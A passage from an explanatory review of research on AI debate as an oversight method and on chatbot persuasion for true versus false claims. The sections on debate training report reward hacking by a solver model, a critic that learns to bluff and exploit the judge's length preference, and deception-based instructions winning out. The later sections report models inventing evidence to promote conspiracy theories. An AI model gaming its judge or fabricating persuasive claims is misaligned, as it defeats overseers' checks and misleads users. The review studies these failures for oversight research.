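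Several judges may do better than one. When the researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When they gave more weight to confident voters, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from existing answers, so the members never voted together. Among participants who did talk to one another after the debate, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it.

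More confident people were somewhat more likely to be right. Among people who had read a debate on their question, those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher were right 75% of the time. They made up just over a quarter of the sample, so an organisation that relied only on such judges would have to leave most questions undecided or keep asking more people.

### When one side uses biasing rhetoric

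In the experiments so far, the two advocates usually argued in much the same way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University (2026) tested what happens if one of them also exploits the weaknesses of human judgement. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One advocate accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both worked from the same story and had instructions not to make up facts. The judges had not read the story and relied on what the advocates told them.

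The researchers produced 68 debates. Four were plain, one for each story. In the other 64, one side used rhetoric aimed at one of four known biases, such as the tendency to be impressed by length or by technical language. That side was telling the truth in only some of the debates. Each of 369 participants read a single debate and named the person they thought was guilty.

On average, the rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Suppose half the readers of a plain debate would blame the gardener. About 59% would blame him if his accuser used the biasing rhetoric, and about 41% if the advocate accusing someone else used it. Switching the rhetoric from one side to the other could therefore change the verdict of about one reader in six.

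No single kind of rhetoric had a statistically significant effect. The four estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, all in the expected direction, but too few people saw each kind to rule out chance. There is good evidence that the texts as a whole swayed readers, but only weak evidence about which of them did.

Liu and colleagues also tested each altered debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed in the other direction. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary one-sided prose would probably have a smaller effect. But a sponsor could run the same kind of test before publishing, so the figure may be realistic for a careful campaign.

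Nobody in the study read the same rhetoric from one advocate without an opponent, so the results cannot show whether hearing the other side protected people. The shift might have been much larger if no one had replied. The experiment shows that debate does not make people immune to biasing rhetoric, but it gives no reason to prefer one advocate to two.

Liu and colleagues attribute another, larger effect to the order of speaking. Judges were right 63% of the time when the advocate for the true culprit spoke first and 41% when that advocate spoke second. However, the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two. If the stories where it spoke first were easier, the same gap could appear even if order made no difference.

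Together, those two percentages mean that participants were right only about 52% of the time overall. The biasing rhetoric cannot explain this, because it helped the true side as often as the false one. The puzzles were hard by design, since the innocent suspect in each was the one readers of the original story had most often suspected. But even though both advocates had the whole story and neither could invent evidence, the true side had almost no advantage. This counts against the idea that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, although four stories are too few to settle the question.

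Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. People who correctly noticed which side was using biasing rhetoric were less likely to agree with that side (48%, compared with 63% of other participants). Spotting the rhetoric may have protected them, or they may have already rejected that side's case and so been readier to call it biased. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

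### What the second advocate adds

Four studies compared debate with a single advocate, and one of them did so twice, first with human advocates and then with AI models. The percentages below are correct verdicts by human judges:

| Experiment | No advocate | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human advocates (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74 | 84 |
| Stories, AI advocates (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80 | 78 |
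| Stories, stronger AI advocates (Khan and colleagues) | 60 | below 88 | 88 |
| COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 61 to 63 | 60 | 70 |
| Little-known technologies (Carro and colleagues) | 41 to 51 | 49 | 58 |

(Where two figures appear in the second column, they are the first verdicts of the people who went on to hear one advocate or two.)

Debate outperformed a single advocate (consultancy) in every experiment except the one with the weakest AI models. This seems to be mainly because an opponent stops people from abandoning correct beliefs. In the technology experiment, about a fifth of participants switched from wrong to right under either format, but many more switched from right to wrong after hearing one side than after hearing a debate. Similarly, in the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges gave up a correct verdict in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate had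 no statistically significant advantage over consultancy in correcting judges who started out wrong.

This advantage depends heavily on how often the single advocate is wrong. In all these experiments the researchers made the consultant defend a falsehood about half the time, so people who trusted it completely would be right only about half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people's mistakes when they supervise AI, notes that other researchers have criticised using this kind of consultancy, in which the advocate cannot choose its answer, as a benchmark for debate.

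Rahman and colleagues' detailed results make it possible to estimate how much the assumption matters. Their judges ended up right 84% of the time when the lone advocate was defending the correct verdict and 37% of the time when it was defending the wrong one. After debates they were right 70% of the time. If people responded in the same way to advocates that were right more often, the results would look like this:

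| How often the lone advocate is right | Judges right after hearing it | Judges right after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% |

On these figures, a single adviser that is right more than about 70% of the time is more useful than a debate. The calculation is rough, and it probably understates how useful a reliable adviser is, because people would learn to trust one that was usually right. When an honest adviser has the correct answer, an opponent mostly gives people reasons to doubt it. That risk is worth taking if the adviser may be deceiving people or works for a sponsor, but not for someone asking a dependable chatbot about a museum's opening time.

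Debate improved people's judgments by 28 points compared with hearing no advocate in Khan and colleagues' experiment, by about 7 points on the COVID-19 claims, and by between 4 and 16 points on the unfamiliar technologies. It did not help in Parrish's experiments. The gain was largest when advocates could show the judge genuine passages from a text she could not see, and smaller when she had to take their evidence on trust.

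Some of these gains may have come from the facts the advocates mentioned rather than from the debate itself. Parrish's judges benefited from well-chosen extracts, even though the arguments did not help them. A fair test would give one group a debate and another a neutral summary of the same evidence, or ten minutes with a search engine. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues included such a comparison group, so their results show that people can learn from two opposed AI advocates, but not that debate is the best way to teach them.

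## What happens when AI systems are trained to win debates

Irving and his co-authors proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Two debaters would argue about a huge number of questions, and training would reinforce whatever helped the winner. If a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, the debaters should become more truthful. If the judge has weaknesses, the debaters may learn to exploit them instead.

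People cannot judge enough debates to train a large model, so researchers usually use a weaker AI model as the judge. Training then reinforces whatever arguments the judge picks as winners, including those it picks by mistake.

### How well AI models judge debates

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, on subjects including reading comprehension, mathematics, coding and logic. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on all nine. Compared with having the judge answer directly, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Judges did better still if they read the article themselves. On other questions the benefit was small or absent. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate on text questions that came without an article.

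The researchers also looked at cases where the AI defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how training would work. A lone advocate convinced the judge about as often when its chosen answer was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

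Newer judges have not settled the matter. Carro and colleagues gave their debates about little-known technologies to AI models as well as to people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.0 |
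| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and the tiny Gemma model fell to about the level of guessing. But these judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from the debates than the people in the main debate group, who began at 41% accuracy. Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by instructing some judges to hold a false belief about the topic. After the debates, the accuracy of misinformed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while that of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. This is a poor substitute for real ignorance, because a model that holds on to a false belief may just be following its instructions.

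Larger panels of AI judges did no better than smaller ones. When every judge on a three-member panel was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7%. On panels that mixed different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

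### A critic whose claims the judge can check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything the debaters see. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this with consultancy, in which the judge saw only the solution and the argument for it. Neither format forced a model to defend an answer it had rejected, which makes this a fairer test of consultancy than the experiments with human judges.

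The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 44% because it recognises none of the incorrect ones.

The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of verdicts that turned out to be right:

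| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

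Of the five results, only the top three gains are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. Most of the benefit came from catching errors. In the three pairs that improved, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, it had almost no such advantage, so the judge had little to learn from it. All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so being a better checker than writer was not enough to make debate useful.

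The judge also had to check the criticism instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. If the critic says that a program crashes when it receives an empty list, a good judge works through the program with an empty list, while a poor one summarises what the author and the critic said and picks a side. The two judges that gained nothing from debate did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken.

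Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more, because both held in three pairs and both failed in the other two. The pairs that improved were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the difference.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the pairs that improved, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the whole exchange or only the opening statements. On these tasks the critic could often point to the faulty step immediately, which left little for rebuttals to narrow down. For problems like these, a developer could get most of the benefit from one independent critique.

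### What the solver learns

None of these experiments trained the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first evidence that training models to debate makes judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt found no significant gain. But developers ultimately want a model that gives better answers, and a judge can become more accurate without the model's answers improving.

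Kenton and colleagues assessed the answers themselves in their debates over mathematics problems, where Alice writes a solution and Bob writes a critique. They trained Alice in three ways. In the first, the weaker judge saw only her solution. In the second, it also read Bob's critique. In the third, an answer key replaced the judge, giving a rough estimate of what Alice could learn from perfect marking.

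Without Bob, training led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Alice's accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. Alice had learned tricks unrelated to mathematics, and one of them appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

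With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. On problems outside the training set, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary AI judging and perfect marking (2.1 of 4.7 points).

The two-point gain is small. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The levelling off matters more because, on tasks without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that does not ruin the model if they train it for too long.

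Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training overrode the instruction and she ended up about as accurate as usual, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is encouraging, but a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a single instruction.

### What the critic learns

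Bob's development was less encouraging. When told to confirm correct solutions, he often conceded early in training but rarely later, and he ended up behaving just as he did when told to attack. Some of his criticisms exposed real gaps in Alice's reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

With no length limit, Bob won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that current models will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

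In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues say that after training they would keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case he can whatever the truth, and they accept that he may lie if this makes Alice more accurate. But one model plays both parts, so discarding Bob's critiques does not remove what the model learned by writing them. Someone who wanted one-sided attacks could ask it to play Bob again. The researchers did not test whether Bob's tactics would work as well on people as they did on the judge.

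Another experiment separated knowing the truth from persuading a judge of it. The researchers used the answer key to reward Bob for judging Alice's solutions correctly, and he learned to do this reasonably well. He improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too hard to change. Either way, arguing for the truth gave Bob less of an advantage than proponents of debate assume.

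Letting Alice reply to Bob helped when the judge was especially weak. After the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the judge performed best when Alice could reply and worst when there was no critic. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they had not trained their debaters to win. In this study Bob had learned to bluff, so Alice had more to correct, though her replies were often as exaggerated as his attacks.

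Kenton and colleagues report that another team trained a smaller model on easier mathematics problems. Its solutions also became more accurate, but its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Debate training can therefore improve the answers while making the arguments about them more misleading.

The critic may not need training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic recovered much of the lost accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no significant further gain.

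In preliminary tests, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. Both results could be right, because Alice might learn over a long training run to get around a critic that never changes, which cannot happen when researchers pick from a fixed pool of solutions. Arcadia's main tests also used only 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a small benefit.

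### Who chooses the sides

It may matter whether a debater agrees with the answer researchers assign it to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when they reworded the question, and treated each model's answer as its belief. They admit that this is a weak measure. The models then argued both sides before an AI judge.

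All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when a different AI model compared single arguments without being told which side the models believed, it tended to prefer the ones they had written against their beliefs. It rated those arguments clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence.

The paper suggests that arguing against a belief takes more effort, which produces more elaborate arguments. The judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, regardless of who was arguing. If it shared the debaters' opinions, as models trained on similar text might, the side they preferred could win even with worse arguments.

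Assigning sides could therefore weaken the case for whichever answer the models would not choose on their own. This favors the correct answer when the models are right. If they share a misconception, the debater defending the correct answer starts at a disadvantage, and the judge may have the same misconception. Someone who asks a chatbot for both sides of a dispute could likewise get a weaker case for the side the model would not choose, and not notice because both essays may look equally polished.

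Letting debaters choose a side creates a different problem, because they may adopt the judge's opinion over their own. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a model's own, the model often switched to the judge's side, but it rarely switched without such a description. Developers who let debaters choose should therefore avoid telling them what the judge thinks. Elasky and colleagues let the solver pick its answer and the critic agree with it, so neither had to argue against its own view. Bob could also agree, but he learned not to because of how he was rewarded.

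### Rewarding agreement instead of victory

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose removing the competition from debate. Two expert models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns, and then a weaker model gives the final answer.

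The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two experts had given different answers and one of them was right. In the debates, neither expert could change its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over three sets of questions and two weak judges:

| Experts | Judge alone | Separate advice from both | Debate | Collaboration | Better expert alone |
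|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Average | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set. With GPT-4o and Claude, however, the judge did better still when the two experts advised it without communicating with each other. On average, accepting the better expert's answer would have beaten every method, although a weak judge may be unable to identify the better expert.

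The experts almost always reached agreement, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore depended on which expert gave way. If the expert with the right answer gave way, both ended up wrong and the judge had no warning, a failure that Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. In a debate, the judge can at least see the disagreement. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 or 4 points better.

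Jiang and colleagues assume the experts are honest and did not train them. If developers rewarded agreement, two copies of a model might learn to agree quickly even when they were wrong, just as Bob learned to object even when Alice was right.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared competition with cooperation by changing only the debaters' goal within the same debate format. They started with 35 sets of instructions for debaters and, for 20 generations, discarded the lower-ranked half and had a model write variations on the rest. They selected instructions either for winning debates or for enabling pairs of debaters to help the judge find the right answer.

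Debate instructions selected over successive generations for winning led judges to the right answer on new questions at least as often as instructions selected for truth. Their drop in accuracy from practice questions to new ones was also up to 13.94% smaller. The debates were about stories that the judges could not read, the setting where debate has worked best. In one run, instructions based on rational argument led for most generations, but those based on deception overtook them in the last two.

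## Whether an AI persuades as well for falsehood as for truth

A propagandist's chatbot usually talks to one person at a time, without the opponent a debater would face. This would matter less if chatbots were much better at convincing people of true claims than false ones, because liars would then gain less from them than their critics would. Researchers have tested this by having the same model argue for the truth with some people and for a falsehood with others.

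### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. A language model then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half. Participants typically sent it four or five messages, then rated their belief again. An AI fact-checker with web access classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

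The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and instructions that allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

In the second experiment, the standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, still tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o backed the idea with invented evidence.

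Large shifts in belief were more common towards the truth, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory persuaded many people that it might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely. Part of this gap may exist because participants started at 55 on average, so more of them had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

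People did not seem to find the misleading AI suspicious. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative and about equally biased, and their trust in AI grew slightly more after talking to it. This may be because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI agreed with them while the debunking AI contradicted them. However, when Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, across all four experiments, participants rated the debunking AI somewhat higher. They do not explain the reversal.

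The truth had a much clearer advantage in what people were willing to repeat. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, though nobody posted anything. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Promoting the theory had little effect on willingness to share. Even the two models that did best at it raised the proportion who would share a supporting post by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe, since sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation.

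### When listeners know enough to resist

Few people know enough about a conspiracy theory to catch an invented fact. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers to test whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. University students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it, whether right or wrong.

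In the first experiment, the last conversation was always about a question the student had answered with little confidence, and the model always disagreed with the student's answer. The model changed the student's mind 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students answered 51% of these questions correctly before the conversation and 47% after it.

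Correct arguments persuaded students more often than wrong ones in their first conversations, which were about questions they had answered very confidently. Across two experiments, when the model disagreed with the students, it changed their minds 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if the students were right. Jones and colleagues think that people who know something about a subject can notice mistakes, while people who are unsure have little to check an argument against.

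Experience with an unreliable assistant made students harder to persuade only if they were told it had been wrong, as readers of political arguments seldom are. Some students had an assistant that argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. If they saw the correct answer after each one, it persuaded 61% of them in the fifth, compared with 95% for an assistant that had always been right. If they never saw the correct answers, the figures were 89% and 90%.

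In a third experiment, an AI tried to talk students out of correct answers they were about 95% sure of. A message that only named the wrong answer persuaded 17% of them, and a conversation persuaded 42%. Something in the conversation therefore persuades people beyond the fact that an AI has given an answer.

### Why the number of claims matters

An AI may persuade by supplying information. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, describes experiments in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Offering facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction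 to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

Across the eight strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the combinations of model, training and instructions. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points.

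Some of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the evidence comes from 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on British policies, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

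| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

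The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

This limit cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also cut everything else the AI wrote, so the result shows only that volume matters. Two other findings suggest that the facts themselves matter. The limit lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned from it by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of feeling understood by only 7. Persuasion was also more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. Costello's experiments fit this pattern. The standard GPT-4o wrote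 about 50% more than the version without safeguards, but it made nearly the same number of relevant factual claims and was no more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. People may also take many arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. Additional claims also bring diminishing returns. At 0.3 points per claim, the 25 claims the AI lost under the limit would have added 7.5 points, but losing them reduced its persuasive effect by only 4.2.

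Other evidence shows limits to the explanation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30-to-60-second campaign videos on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the videos, even though videos that short can include only a few facts.

Facts also seem to change opinions more than actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who said they had learned more from a conversation changed their attitudes more but were no more likely to act. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI raising money for a charity to explain what a donation would achieve. People who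 talked to it gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who had an unrelated chat, while people who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

### More claims, fewer of them true

A chatbot that has to keep producing facts may start making them up. In the study of 19 models, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to be lower where persuasion was stronger. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Using 25 and 10 as round numbers, the instruction to use facts about doubled the number of accurate claims, from 8 to 16, and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones, from 2 to 9 or 10.

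Training had a similar effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues used a model trained to predict persuasiveness to select each reply, smaller open models became 2.3 points more persuasive, and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

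The falsehoods appear to be a by-product of the search for more claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Lying therefore persuades no better than telling the truth, and no worse if listeners cannot detect it.

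Listeners mostly could not tell when a persuader was making false claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether the listener felt lied to (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The errors may fall more heavily on one side. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, which *Nature* published in the same month as the study of 19 models. The study randomly assigned people to chatbots that promoted opposing candidates. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points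 towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Chatbots that could not use facts were far less persuasive.

In all three countries, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for left-leaning ones. The Canadian chatbots backed either Mark Carney or the Conservative Pierre Poilievre, and the Polish ones Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki of the Law and Justice party (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the difference appeared even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. An AI checked the claims, but the researchers validated it against professional fact-checkers and confirmed the difference with politically balanced groups of ordinary people. David Rand, a senior researcher, told AFP, in a report carried by Vanguard, that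 the models were probably reproducing a pattern in their training data, because right-leaning material on the internet tends to be less accurate.

A chatbot that argues every side could write two equally fluent essays, one with more errors than the other. Anthropic's test of even-handedness might not detect the difference, so the reader would have to check the facts in both.

### Holding the AI to accurate claims

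Developers might be able to filter out falsehoods if listeners can't. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues gave the standard GPT-4o the same task but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a conspiracy theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its arguments for the theory raised belief by about 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while debunking still lowered belief by about 11. The researchers describe this experiment as exploratory because they had not preregistered it separately.

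In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. Since belief rose by 4.6 points on average overall, it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the others. Having to argue from accurate claims therefore reduced the average rise by about 4 points, and the model's failure to promote the theory reduced it by about 3. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the instruction's success to those failures, but their figures suggest a more even split.

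This result complicates the idea that only the number of claims matters. Averaged over both sides, the number of relevant factual claims per conversation barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0, yet the case for the conspiracy theory became much weaker. A likely explanation is that an advocate who can invent evidence can always supply the fact the argument needs, while one who has to stay accurate soon runs short of good evidence for a false theory, but not for a true account. On many policy questions, both sides have plenty of accurate facts, so the instruction to stay accurate would probably create a smaller gap in persuasiveness between them.

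But accurate claims can still mislead. In the quarter of conversations where the standard model's claims were most accurate, promoting the theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points. The model could pick out suspicious-looking facts, leave out their context, and place them side by side to imply something false.

Whoever runs the model also has to want the instruction, and a propagandist would simply leave it out. For the fourth experiment, the researchers tested four of the most advanced models available at the time, with their ordinary safeguards but with permission to invent evidence. The table compares three of them with GPT-4o:

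| Model | Belief change, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and in most of the rest it argued against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. A capable model can therefore favour the truth without its user telling it to, but Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the instruction to mislead in 88% to 97% of conversations.

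Of those three models, Claude made the fewest false claims when arguing for a conspiracy theory and raised belief in it the most. This fits the view that falsehoods are not what makes an argument persuasive, but three models are too few to establish it, particularly since Gemini also refused more often than the other two.

A safeguard of this kind makes the developer's idea of truth very important. If a model is wrong about something, an instruction to be accurate will weaken the case for the correct answer. The instruction also conflicts with a request for the best case for both sides. A model that argues the false side less forcefully may produce a lopsided pair of essays, which helps a reader who wants to know what is true but not a student who has to defend the false side in a debate.

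### What happens when somebody answers

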